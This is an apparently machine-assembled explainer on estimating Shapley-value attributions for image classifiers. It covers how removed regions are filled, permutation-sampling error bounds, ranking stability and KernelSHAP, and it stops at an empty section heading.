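# Sampling Shapley values to explain image classifiers: limited evaluations and the choice of fill for removed regions

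## What a Shapley value of an image region is

An image classifier is a model, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "bird". The class with the largest number is the model's prediction. The numbers may be raw scores, called logits, or probabilities that add up to one. A network computes them in millions of arithmetic steps, and a person cannot tell from reading those steps which part of the image led to the prediction. Feature attribution methods address this problem by giving each part of the input a score for its influence on a single prediction. A Shapley value is one such score. It is the change in the model's output when one part of the image is added to a set of other visible parts, averaged over all such sets.

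The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players divide what they earn together. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, credits it to Lloyd Shapley and dates it to 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to single predictions, treating the values of the input features as the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name most people know it by, SHAP, and showed that six existing explanation methods share its additive form, a constant plus one score for each part of the input.

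### From a classifier to a game

To treat an image as a game, an analyst first divides it into regions, each of which will receive a score. A region can be a single pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel (a group of similar neighbouring pixels). A coalition is a set of regions that stay visible while a fill covers all the others. The fill is often black, which sets the covered pixels to zero brightness, but it can also be grey, a blur, or an average of other images.

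The value function v(S) is the model's output for a class the analyst picks, when the regions in coalition S are visible and the fill covers the rest. Each run of the model on such an image is called an evaluation. v(S) is the output on the original image if S contains every region, and the output on an image of only fill if S is empty. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, stress that the class stays fixed across all coalitions, even where hiding regions changes the predicted label. The same region can therefore have a positive score for one class and a negative score for another. The marginal contribution of a region i to a coalition S is v(S with i) minus v(S), which takes two evaluations.

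The fill is necessary because a machine learning model is not a game by default, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. The model expects a complete input, and most image classifiers have no way to mark a region as absent, so someone has to choose what to put in its place.

Many other explanation methods require the same decision. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classes 26 of them as removal-based explanations, which measure influence by removing parts of the input. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it records, and how it summarises the results into an explanation. Occlusion sets one region at a time to zero and records the change in the prediction. LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs on many partly hidden images. A Shapley attribution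 can use the same fill and model output as either method and differ only in how it summarises the results.

Occlusion takes far less computation than the Shapley value, but it can miss the contribution of redundant regions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so removing one value at a time gives both a score of zero, although together they determine the result. If both are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of the result being 1 is 3/4. Revealing either value raises this to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing more. The Shapley value divides the rise of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each. Photographs may well contain this kind of redundancy, since the output of a classifier that can recognise a cat from either ear will hardly change when one ear is hidden.

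### The formula and its properties

Let N be the set of all n regions. The Shapley value of region i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and the square bracket holds the marginal contribution of i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S are visible just before i appears, if we start from an image that is all fill and reveal the regions one by one in a random order. This is because the regions in S can come before i in |S|! orders, the remaining regions can come after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in total. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders.

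Nagarajan and colleagues also explain the weights by coalition size. Each size from 0 to n − 1 receives the same total weight, 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With 16 regions, the single coalition of size 0 gets a weight of 1/16, while the 6,435 coalitions of size 7 share the same weight. Half of the total weight falls on coalitions with seven or fewer visible regions. Under black fill, these are images more than half black before the region is added, and the classifier's behaviour on them counts as much as its behaviour on the more complete ones.

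The formula earns its standing from four properties, which Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, a university lecture, list as follows:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the output on the full image minus the output on the image that is all fill.
- **Symmetry.** Two regions that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same score.
- **Null player.** A region that never changes the output, whichever other regions are visible, scores zero.
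- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Averaging the outputs of two classifiers, for instance, averages the explanations.

Only the Shapley value has all four properties. A related rule, the Banzhaf value, gives every coalition the same weight regardless of size, and its scores need not add up to the total.

### An example with three regions

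Take an image with three regions, A, B and C, and a classifier whose output is the probability of the predicted class. Under black fill the eight coalitions have these values:

| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Three regions can appear in six orders. In the order A, B, C the output starts at 0.10 on the black image, rises to 0.50 when A appears, rises again to 0.90 with B, and stays there when C completes the picture. A has added 0.40, B has added 0.40 and C nothing. In the order B, A, C the output goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.90, so B adds only 0.20 and A adds 0.60. All six orders together give:

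| Order of appearance | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0** |

The scores are 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0 for C. They sum to 0.80, which is the full image's 0.90 minus the black image's 0.10, as efficiency requires. The formula gives the same scores. For A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for B alone and C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together, so the score is 0.40/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.50.

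Region A raises the output by 0.40 on its own and B raises it by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.80. The extra 0.20 appears only when both are visible. Shapley's rule splits such a joint effect equally among the regions that produce it, so A and B each get 0.10, which brings their scores to 0.50 and 0.30. Simpler rules miscount the joint effect. Removing one region at a time from the full image gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, a total of 1.00, because the joint effect is counted twice. Showing one region at a time on black gives A 0.40 and B 0.20, a total of 0.60, because the joint effect is not counted.

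The score of 0.50 is still an average. A adds 0.40 to the output when B is hidden and 0.60 when B is visible, but never exactly 0.50. A region's effect can vary much more than this, raising the output in some coalitions and lowering it in others. Nagarajan and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which every dog, some cats and no birds carried a red marker. In a cat picture, the marker can lower the "cat" output when the whole image is visible, yet lower it less, or even raise it, when little else is visible. Shapley values often gave such markers more importance than did the least core, a rival rule from game theory that puts limits on each coalition separately instead of averaging over them. The problem is averaging itself, so even exact Shapley values can hide the fact that a region works against the prediction in the complete image, which is the one the user cares about.

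### The cost of an exact answer

Three regions needed eight evaluations, since each coalition's value is used in several orders. Each additional region doubles the number, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more region in the same time. An image cut into 16 patches has 65,536 coalitions, which is laborious but possible to evaluate. With 196 patches, there are $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$, and evaluating them all at a million per second would take more than $10^{45}$ years.

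Computing an exact Shapley value for an arbitrary classifier requires evaluating every coalition, because each one has a weight above zero in the formula. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard. *ShapBPT* (2026) describes it as at least #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Exact methods exist for models with a known and convenient structure, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) names decision trees and linear models among them. Estimators that treat the model as a closed box cannot use such structure. Covert and Lee put the practical limit for evaluating every coalition at about 20 players, which means 1,048,576 coalitions.

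### Why the regions are usually patches or superpixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size, has 50,176 pixels, so scoring each one separately would take far more computation than scoring regions. The result would also be hard to read, because a single pixel has little meaning by itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that users can't be expected to follow an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, and that an explanation may have to use different units from the model's inputs.

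Patches suit vision transformers particularly well, because these networks cut their input into squares and process each square as a unit. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses the typical 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Researchers who need exact answers merge patches into larger blocks. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) groups 144 patches into a 4 by 4 grid, which makes it feasible to try all 65,536 coalitions.

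Superpixels are regions whose borders follow the content of the image instead of a grid. The most widely used method, SLIC, spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre by combined colour and position, and repeats until the groups settle. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), this reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions while keeping important object boundaries. Analysts often use fewer regions. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses 50 for one of the methods it compares, which still leaves about $10^{15}$ coalitions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also lists object proposals and semantic masks as options, which are meant to outline whole objects or their parts.

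The choice of unit affects the explanation. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that a superpixel may split one structure or merge several, and that patch borders ignore the content of the image. Some model behaviour cannot be explained by any division into regions. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

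Changing the regions also changes the game, and can change how much credit the same pixels receive. Suppose that three regions raise the output by 0.30, but only when all three are visible. Each scores 0.10. If two of them are merged, the game has two players, who receive 0.15 each. The merged pixels now have 0.15 instead of 0.20, although the classifier, image and fill are unchanged. How much this matters depends on the use. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses Shapley values to rank examples by how much a model's answer to a question about an image depends on the question's wording. Three ways of grouping the patches, with between 12 and about 71 image regions, gave nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991 (1 means identical). This is good evidence that a summary of each whole example is stable across groupings, but weaker evidence that the score of any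 particular region is, since the comparison did not test region scores.

### Two sources of trouble

Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms for Shapley explanations by how they remove features and how they estimate the average. Removal and estimation can each make an explanation misleading, for unrelated reasons.

The fill is part of the value function, so the scores depend on it however carefully the analyst computes them. Region C in the example scores zero, which means only that replacing its pixels with black never changed the output. C may be background that plays no part in the prediction, or it may be a black object. Covering a black object with black leaves the image unchanged, so the object scores zero however the classifier uses it. Chen and colleagues point out that pixels that match a fixed fill cannot receive credit. The four properties do not prevent this, because they hold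 for the value function, which includes the fill, and not for the model alone. Covert and Lee show explanations of handwritten digits in which empty areas carry information, since the lack of a top line is evidence against a nine. If the digits are white on black, a black fill leaves those areas unchanged, and they score zero no matter how many evaluations the analyst runs.

Sampling too few coalitions causes a different kind of error, which more evaluations do reduce. In practice an analyst has an evaluation budget, the largest number of evaluations allowed for one explanation, and must estimate the Shapley values from a sample. Permutation sampling, for instance, averages over a few random orders. In the example, a single order would give A a score of 0.40 or 0.60 instead of the exact 0.50, and B a score of 0.40 or 0.20 instead of 0.30. Only C's score would be exact in every order. Real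 images need large samples. To explain one photograph of a brown bear, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses 50,000 samples to estimate a matrix whose rows add up to the Shapley values, and reports that 1,000 samples took roughly an hour. Covert, Kim and Lee found that KernelSHAP, the regression-based estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, needs more than 100,000 samples to converge on vision transformers. Budgets are often much smaller, such as the 1,500 coalition evaluations per example that *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses to run KernelSHAP.

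## How removal cycles estimate the values, and what a cap on them does

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a few random orders of the regions instead of all of them. It computes each region's marginal contribution in every sampled order, then averages the results for each region, as van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016) describe for players in a game in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace random sampling for Shapley values to Mann and Shapley's 1960 analysis of voting in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) gave a version for any game.

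### The procedure for an image

Applied to an image, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the complete image and on the image that is all fill, and keep both outputs.
2. Put the regions in a random order.
3. Start from the fill and restore the regions one at a time in that order. Run the model after each step, and record the change in output as the marginal contribution of the region just restored.
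4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new random order each time. After m repeats, average the m changes for each region.

One pass through steps 2 and 3 is a removal cycle. An analyst can also run the cycle in reverse, starting from the complete image and covering the regions one by one, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order.

Captum, an open-source library for the neural-network framework PyTorch, implements this procedure as *Shapley Value Sampling*. By default it runs 25 cycles and fills removed regions with zeros. A zero fill is black if the model takes raw brightness values, but many models expect images with the average colour subtracted, and for them it is that average, a flat, greyish colour. The default also treats every number in the input as a separate feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so 25 cycles would take about 3.8 million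 evaluations. To score patches instead, a user has to supply a feature mask that assigns each pixel to a patch. With 196 patches, 25 cycles take 4,901 evaluations.

Captum also has an exact version that goes through every order. It takes n × n! evaluations, and the documentation recommends it only for very few features, such as fewer than seven. Six features form only 64 coalitions but need 4,320 evaluations, because the code reruns the model each time a coalition recurs.

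### Why the estimates are unbiased but noisy

Write $S_k$ for the first k regions in an order. The changes in one cycle add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(S_k)-v(S_{k-1})\bigr]=v(S_n)-v(S_0)$$

which is the output on the complete image minus the output on the fill. Every output in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. In the three-region example from the previous section, the sum is 0.80 in every order. The estimates therefore have the efficiency property after a single cycle.

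A correct total does not show that the individual scores are accurate. Van Campen and colleagues describe a three-player game whose exact Shapley values are 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83. Sampling three of the six possible orders gives 3.00, 3.33 and 3.67. Both sets add up to 10, but the sample reverses the true ranking, mainly because it contains no order in which player 1 comes last.

Errors like this have no systematic direction. The Shapley value is the average change over all orders, so it equals the expected change for region i in a random order and the expected average over any number of cycles. The estimator is therefore unbiased. Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, notes that it is also consistent, meaning that it converges on the exact value as the sample grows.

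The usual measure of the remaining noise is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the exact value. If the marginal contributions of region i have standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across orders, the standard error after m cycles is

$$\text{SE}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Region A in the example adds 0.40 or 0.60 with equal chance, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the estimate is 0.10 after one cycle and 0.02 after 25, because it falls with the square root of the number of cycles. Halving it therefore takes four times as many cycles, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

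### What an evaluation budget buys

A cycle over n regions passes through n + 1 images. The all-fill image and the complete image are the same in every cycle, so the analyst needs to run them only once. Each cycle then adds n − 1 new evaluations, and m cycles require m(n − 1) + 2 in total. Each evaluation in between is used twice, as the "after" of one region and the "before" of the next. Chen and colleagues point out that this halves the number of evaluations compared with estimating each region separately.

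A budget of 2,000 evaluations buys very different numbers of cycles depending on the regions:

| Regions | Cost of the first cycle | Complete cycles from 2,000 evaluations | Standard error, as a share of $\sigma_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 blocks | 17 | 133 | 9% |
| 50 superpixels | 51 | 40 | 16% |
| 196 patches | 197 | 10 | 32% |
| 50,176 pixels | 50,177 | 0 | – |

The shares in the last column account only for the number of cycles, but $\sigma_i$ also changes with the size of the regions. For individual pixels, the whole budget covers less than 4% of one cycle.

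Captum's source code reuses the all-fill output but runs the complete image again at the end of every cycle, for a total of mn + 1 evaluations. With 25 cycles over 196 patches, 24 of the 4,901 evaluations are redundant. The "perturbations_per_eval" setting lets the model process several partly hidden images in one call, which can save considerable time on a graphics processor but does not reduce the number of evaluations.

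Sampling each region separately takes more evaluations per contribution but lets the analyst choose how many samples each region gets. A removal cycle records one contribution for every region, including regions whose contributions hardly vary. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding 100 features with no effect to a model of diabetes data with 10 features. The extra features slowed convergence, but least for estimators that shift samples towards the features with the most variable contributions. A photograph with large areas of plain background may present the same problem.

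### How many cycles guarantee a given error

The standard error formula requires $\sigma_i$, which the analyst does not know in advance. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, avoid this by using only the range of the marginal contributions, r, which is the largest possible contribution minus the smallest. They apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent bounded quantities. For an estimate $\hat\phi_i$ from m cycles it gives

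$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable chance of failure δ and solving for m gives

$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If the model's output is a probability, a region can change it by anything from −1 to 1, so r is 2. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, m is 4 × ln(40) / 0.005, or about 2,950 cycles.

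This guarantee covers one region chosen beforehand. To cover all 196 patches at once, the analyst can use the union bound, which adds up their chances of failure. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applies it to permutation sampling. This changes 2/δ in the formula to 2n/δ and raises the requirement to about 7,170 cycles. That is less than two and a half times the number needed for one patch, because n enters only through a logarithm, but it still takes 1.4 million evaluations, about 700 times the budget in the table.

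Bounds of this kind usually overstate the need by a wide margin, because they have to hold for the worst game that fits the assumptions. Here that is a game in which a region swings the output from 0 to 1 in half of the orders and from 1 to 0 in the other half. Region A is much better behaved, and the number of cycles falls quickly as the analyst learns more about it:

| Method | What the analyst knows about A's contributions | Cycles for an error of 0.05 at 95% |
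|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | They lie between −1 and 1 | 2,952 |
| Chebyshev | Their variance is 0.01 | 80 |
| Hoeffding | They lie between 0.40 and 0.60 | 30 |
| Normal approximation | Their standard deviation is 0.10 | 16 |

Chebyshev's inequality, which Maleki and colleagues use when the variance is known, requires $\sigma_i^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ cycles. The normal approximation assumes the average follows a bell curve and requires $(1.96\,\sigma_i/\varepsilon)^2$ cycles, which is the smallest number but comes with no firm guarantee. Maleki and colleagues criticise Castro and colleagues for relying on it, because the bell curve is exact only for infinitely many samples, and the error at a finite number depends on an unknown distribution.

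Their objection has some merit at ten cycles. Suppose a region raises the output by 0.60 in one order out of 20 and has no effect in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.03. The chance that ten random orders all miss its effect is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If they all miss it, the analyst would report a score of zero with an estimated standard error of zero.

The bounds can also make an explanation seem more accurate than it is, if the error they allow is too large for the scores. When the output is a probability, the scores of 196 patches sum to at most 1, so their average is at most about 0.005, a tenth of an allowed error of 0.05. Reducing that error to 0.005 multiplies the number of cycles by 100, to about 717,000. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove a related result for datasets pooled to train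 a model. As the number of datasets I grows, the value of any one of them typically shrinks in proportion to log(I)/I, so a fixed absolute error eventually becomes too large relative to that value for the estimate to be useful. Their assumptions do not fit image patches, which are not independent draws from a common population, but the average patch score also shrinks as the number of patches grows, because the total is fixed.

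### Fewer cycles or shorter ones

An analyst who cannot afford enough complete cycles can run fewer of them, or can cut each one short and fit more into the budget. Running fewer complete cycles makes the scores noisier but leaves them unbiased. Cutting cycles short changes the quantity that the scores estimate, because a region's effect often depends on how much of the image is already visible. In the example the average contributions are:

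| Regions already visible | A adds | B adds | C adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0** | **0.80** |

The Shapley value gives each row the same weight. If the analyst restores only the first region in each order, all the data come from the top row, and the estimates converge to that row's values. If the analyst starts from the complete image and removes only the first region, all the data come from the row for two visible regions. Stopping after two restored regions mixes the top two rows and gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0 if the analyst divides each region's total by the number of times it was restored. More cycles bring the estimates closer to these figures rather than to the Shapley values.

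Each extreme is itself an explanation method. Removing one region from the complete image is the occlusion method from the previous section. ArchAttribute scores a single region by showing it alone on the fill. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced ArchAttribute in 2020 to score groups of features that act together. It shows the group on the baseline and records the change in output.

With 196 patches, either extreme takes 197 evaluations, the same as one complete removal cycle. With so few evaluations, the biased methods can be the better choice. In the example, occlusion misses A's Shapley value by 0.10, and so does a single cycle, which gives either 0.40 or 0.60. But occlusion always ranks A above B, whereas a single cycle gives them both 0.40 in half of the orders. This advantage disappears as the number of evaluations grows. After 25 cycles, A's standard error is 0.02, while occlusion's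 error is still 0.10. Averaging the two extremes gives the exact Shapley values here because no joint effect in the example involves more than two regions, a fact that paired sampling also uses.

Milder forms of shortening also introduce bias. Ten cycles over 196 patches take 1,952 evaluations, which leaves 48 from a limit of 2,000. If the analyst uses them to start an eleventh cycle, the regions restored there get an extra measurement that always comes from a mostly covered image, so it is safer to leave the 48 unused. Ending a cycle as soon as the output reaches its value on the complete image assumes that the remaining regions add nothing. This is true of C in the order A, B, C, but it would be wrong if one remaining region raised the output and another lowered it by the same amount.

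Some methods deliberately restrict the coalitions. L-Shapley and C-Shapley, from Chen and colleagues, measure a region's contribution only to coalitions of its neighbours. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the analyst can evaluate every coalition, and the scores have no sampling noise. They are still biased estimates of the Shapley value because they leave out the effect of distant regions.

### Which rankings survive the noise

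Many users care less about the exact scores than about which regions come out on top. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) warns that running the same estimator twice may give different values. How far the ranking changes with them depends on the gaps between the scores. For two regions whose Shapley values differ by a gap g, the chance that m cycles put them in the wrong order is approximately

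$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,g}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation, across orders, of the difference between their contributions. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, build their bound on ranking errors from terms of this form.

Suppose the three highest-scoring patches in an image have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.09, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is 0.20 for each pair. After ten cycles, the chance that the second patch is ranked above the first is below 0.1%, while the chance that the third is ranked above the second is 44%. A heatmap from ten cycles could therefore be reliable about its brightest patch but close to arbitrary about the order of the next two.

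The same reasoning gives the number of cycles needed to separate two regions. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, derive a formula that for removal cycles becomes

$$m\approx\left(\frac{1.96}{g}\right)^2\sigma_{ij}^2$$

at the 5% level. The gap of 0.20 between the first two patches takes 4 cycles. The gap of 0.01 between the next two takes about 1,540, or 300,000 evaluations.

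The noise in a difference also depends on how the two regions' contributions vary together:

$$\sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\text{Cov}_{ij}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}_{ij}$, is positive if both regions tend to have high contributions in the same cycles. In a removal cycle it is often negative, because the changes have a fixed sum. In the example, the contributions of A and B always sum to 0.80, so when one is higher, the other is lower by the same amount. Each has a standard deviation of 0.10, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.14 if they varied independently. With 196 regions, the fixed sum has little effect on a typical pair, but redundant regions are still hard to compare. For the cat's ears from the previous section, whichever ear appears first in the cycle gets all the credit and the other gets none, so the two ears can easily get quite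 different scores even if their Shapley values are equal.

Kolpaczki and colleagues try to make the covariance positive. In each round, their method draws one random coalition and measures each region's effect on it, removing the region if it is visible and adding it if it is not. A round takes n + 1 evaluations. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation of the difference between A and B from 0.20 to about 0.12. However, the total is no longer fixed, and the scores from one round can add up to 0.60, 0.80 or 1.00. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all the scores best did not always identify the top k regions best, so the choice of estimator should depend on what the explanation is for.

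The gaps between Shapley values in real explanations are often too small to resolve with the evaluations available. Goldwasser and Hooker devised a test of whether the top-ranked feature really has the highest Shapley value. The test accounts for the analyst having picked the feature because it came first in the sample. They ran it on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repeated explanations per input. On German Credit, which has 20 features, the test could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. In an image with 196 patches, the top region must be distinguished from many more others, although the result for any particular image still depends on the gaps between its values.

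### Reporting the error and deciding when to stop

An analyst can estimate the standard error of region i's score as $s_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $s_i$ is the sample standard deviation of the region's m contributions, one from each cycle. To compare two regions, it is better to take the difference between their contributions in each cycle and compute the standard error of the mean difference, which accounts for the covariance. Captum keeps only a running sum of the contributions and returns their averages, so a single call doesn't provide the data for these calculations. Calling the function 25 times with one cycle each, instead of once with 25, provides a standard error for every score. For 196 patches, this takes 4,925 evaluations instead of 4,901.

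Running estimates of this kind also allow early stopping. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stops when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction, such as 0.025, of the span between the highest and lowest scores. The rule was designed for an estimator based on regression, but it works equally well with removal cycles. In the three-region example the scores span 0.50, so the standard error must fall below 0.0125, which takes 65 cycles, although separating A from B takes only about four. In an image with one dominant patch, the rule can instead stop too early, because the wide span satisfies it while the order of the weaker patches is still mostly noise.

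A rule for finding the top k regions only has to separate them from the rest. Kolpaczki and colleagues describe SHAP@K, which computes a confidence interval for each region's score. It repeatedly samples the pair of regions, one inside the top k and one outside, whose intervals overlap most, and stops when no such overlap exceeds a tolerance ε. Goldwasser and Hooker object that the tolerance lets wrong features into the top k if their scores are close enough. For a heatmap, the tolerance seems a reasonable compromise, because swapping two patches whose scores differ by less than 0.01 hardly changes the picture, and identifying the higher-scoring one could take hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

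Checking for significance after every few cycles and stopping at the first success raises the true error rate above the nominal 5%, because each check gives noise another chance to pass the test. The simplest solution is to fix the number of cycles in advance and test once. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two others. SPRT-SHAP uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald introduced in 1945 and which remains valid however often the analyst checks. StableSHAP uses a more powerful ordinary test, but whenever two features fail it, the method discards their samples and draws a new, larger set for both.

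In their experiments, both methods kept the error rate within the chosen limit whenever they reached a conclusion. On four of the five datasets, however, SPRT-SHAP could not confirm the order of the top five features for any input within its sample limit, although for some inputs it could confirm which five they were. StableSHAP confirmed the order on all five datasets and took more samples where the ranking was uncertain. For one person in a census dataset, it stopped sampling marital status after the initial 100 samples, since that feature was far ahead of every other. But StableSHAP depends on sampling each feature separately. In a removal cycle, all regions share the same evaluations, so discarding the samples of two regions would mean discarding the whole run.

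## Estimators that learn more from each evaluation

A removal cycle uses each evaluation for at most two regions. In an image with 196 patches, the evaluation contributes nothing to the other 194 scores, even though the output also depends on which of those patches are visible. The maximum sample reuse (MSR) estimator uses every evaluation for every region. To score region i, it takes a weighted average of the outputs for coalitions that contain i and subtracts a weighted average for those that do not.

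MSR is unbiased but often noisier than removal cycles. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) explain why in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. The noise in a removal cycle depends on the squared differences between the outputs for neighbouring coalitions, which are usually small, while the noise in MSR depends on the squared outputs themselves. Adding 100 to every output would change neither the Shapley values nor the estimates from a removal cycle, but it would make MSR estimates much noisier. The weights on coalitions with and without a region rarely balance in a random sample, so part of the 100 would end up in the region's score.

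Surrogate estimators reuse evaluations without adding this noise. They fit a simple function, the surrogate, to the sampled outputs and return that function's Shapley values, which are quick to compute if the function has the right form. The remaining error comes mainly from the part of v that the surrogate does not fit. All the estimators below work on one image at a time and do not require an explainer trained in advance.

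### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP has the simplest surrogate, a constant plus one score for each visible region. It chooses the scores by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

under the constraint that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. The square bracket holds the surrogate's error on coalition S. If the sum runs over all coalitions, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even when no additive function comes close to v. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

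In the three-region example, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/6. The Shapley values of 0.50, 0.30 and 0 predict these outputs:

| Visible regions | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Prediction | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Error | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Four of the six predictions are wrong, but no other scores that add up to 0.80 have a smaller total squared error. The result depends on both the weights and the constraint. In the earlier example, where three regions raise the output by 0.30 only when all three are present, each region's Shapley value is 0.10. An additive fit with equal weights, a free constant and no constraint on the sum gives each region 0.075, which is its Banzhaf value.

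There are too many coalitions to evaluate them all, so KernelSHAP samples them with probability proportional to their weights. Coalitions with large weights then appear more often, so it can fit the scores by ordinary least squares. It always evaluates the complete image and the fill, so the sum constraint still holds. Many implementations enforce the constraint by giving those two images a very large weight, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* criticises as numerically unstable. Substituting the constraint into the equations avoids the problem.

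In a small sample, the errors no longer balance. If the analyst evaluates only the sets {A} and {B}, the fit gives A 0.40 and B 0.20, and the constraint forces C's score to 0.20. If the analyst evaluates only {A, C} and {B, C}, the scores for A, B and C are 0.60, 0.40 and −0.20. Region C never changes the output, so any removal cycle would give it zero, but KernelSHAP is guaranteed to do so only in the limit of many samples.

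The estimator is consistent, so these errors vanish as the sample grows. Whether it is also unbiased was an open question until Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) pointed out in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* that it cannot be, because a random sample of any size can leave the scores undetermined, for instance by drawing the same coalition every time. In their four-player test game, samples that did determine the scores showed negligible bias. They also proved that the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size and gave a formula for it, which matched the spread of repeated runs in the test game from 256 samples onwards. An analyst can estimate the formula's terms from the sampled outputs, and so attach standard errors to a single run of KernelSHAP.

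### Which coalition sizes to sample

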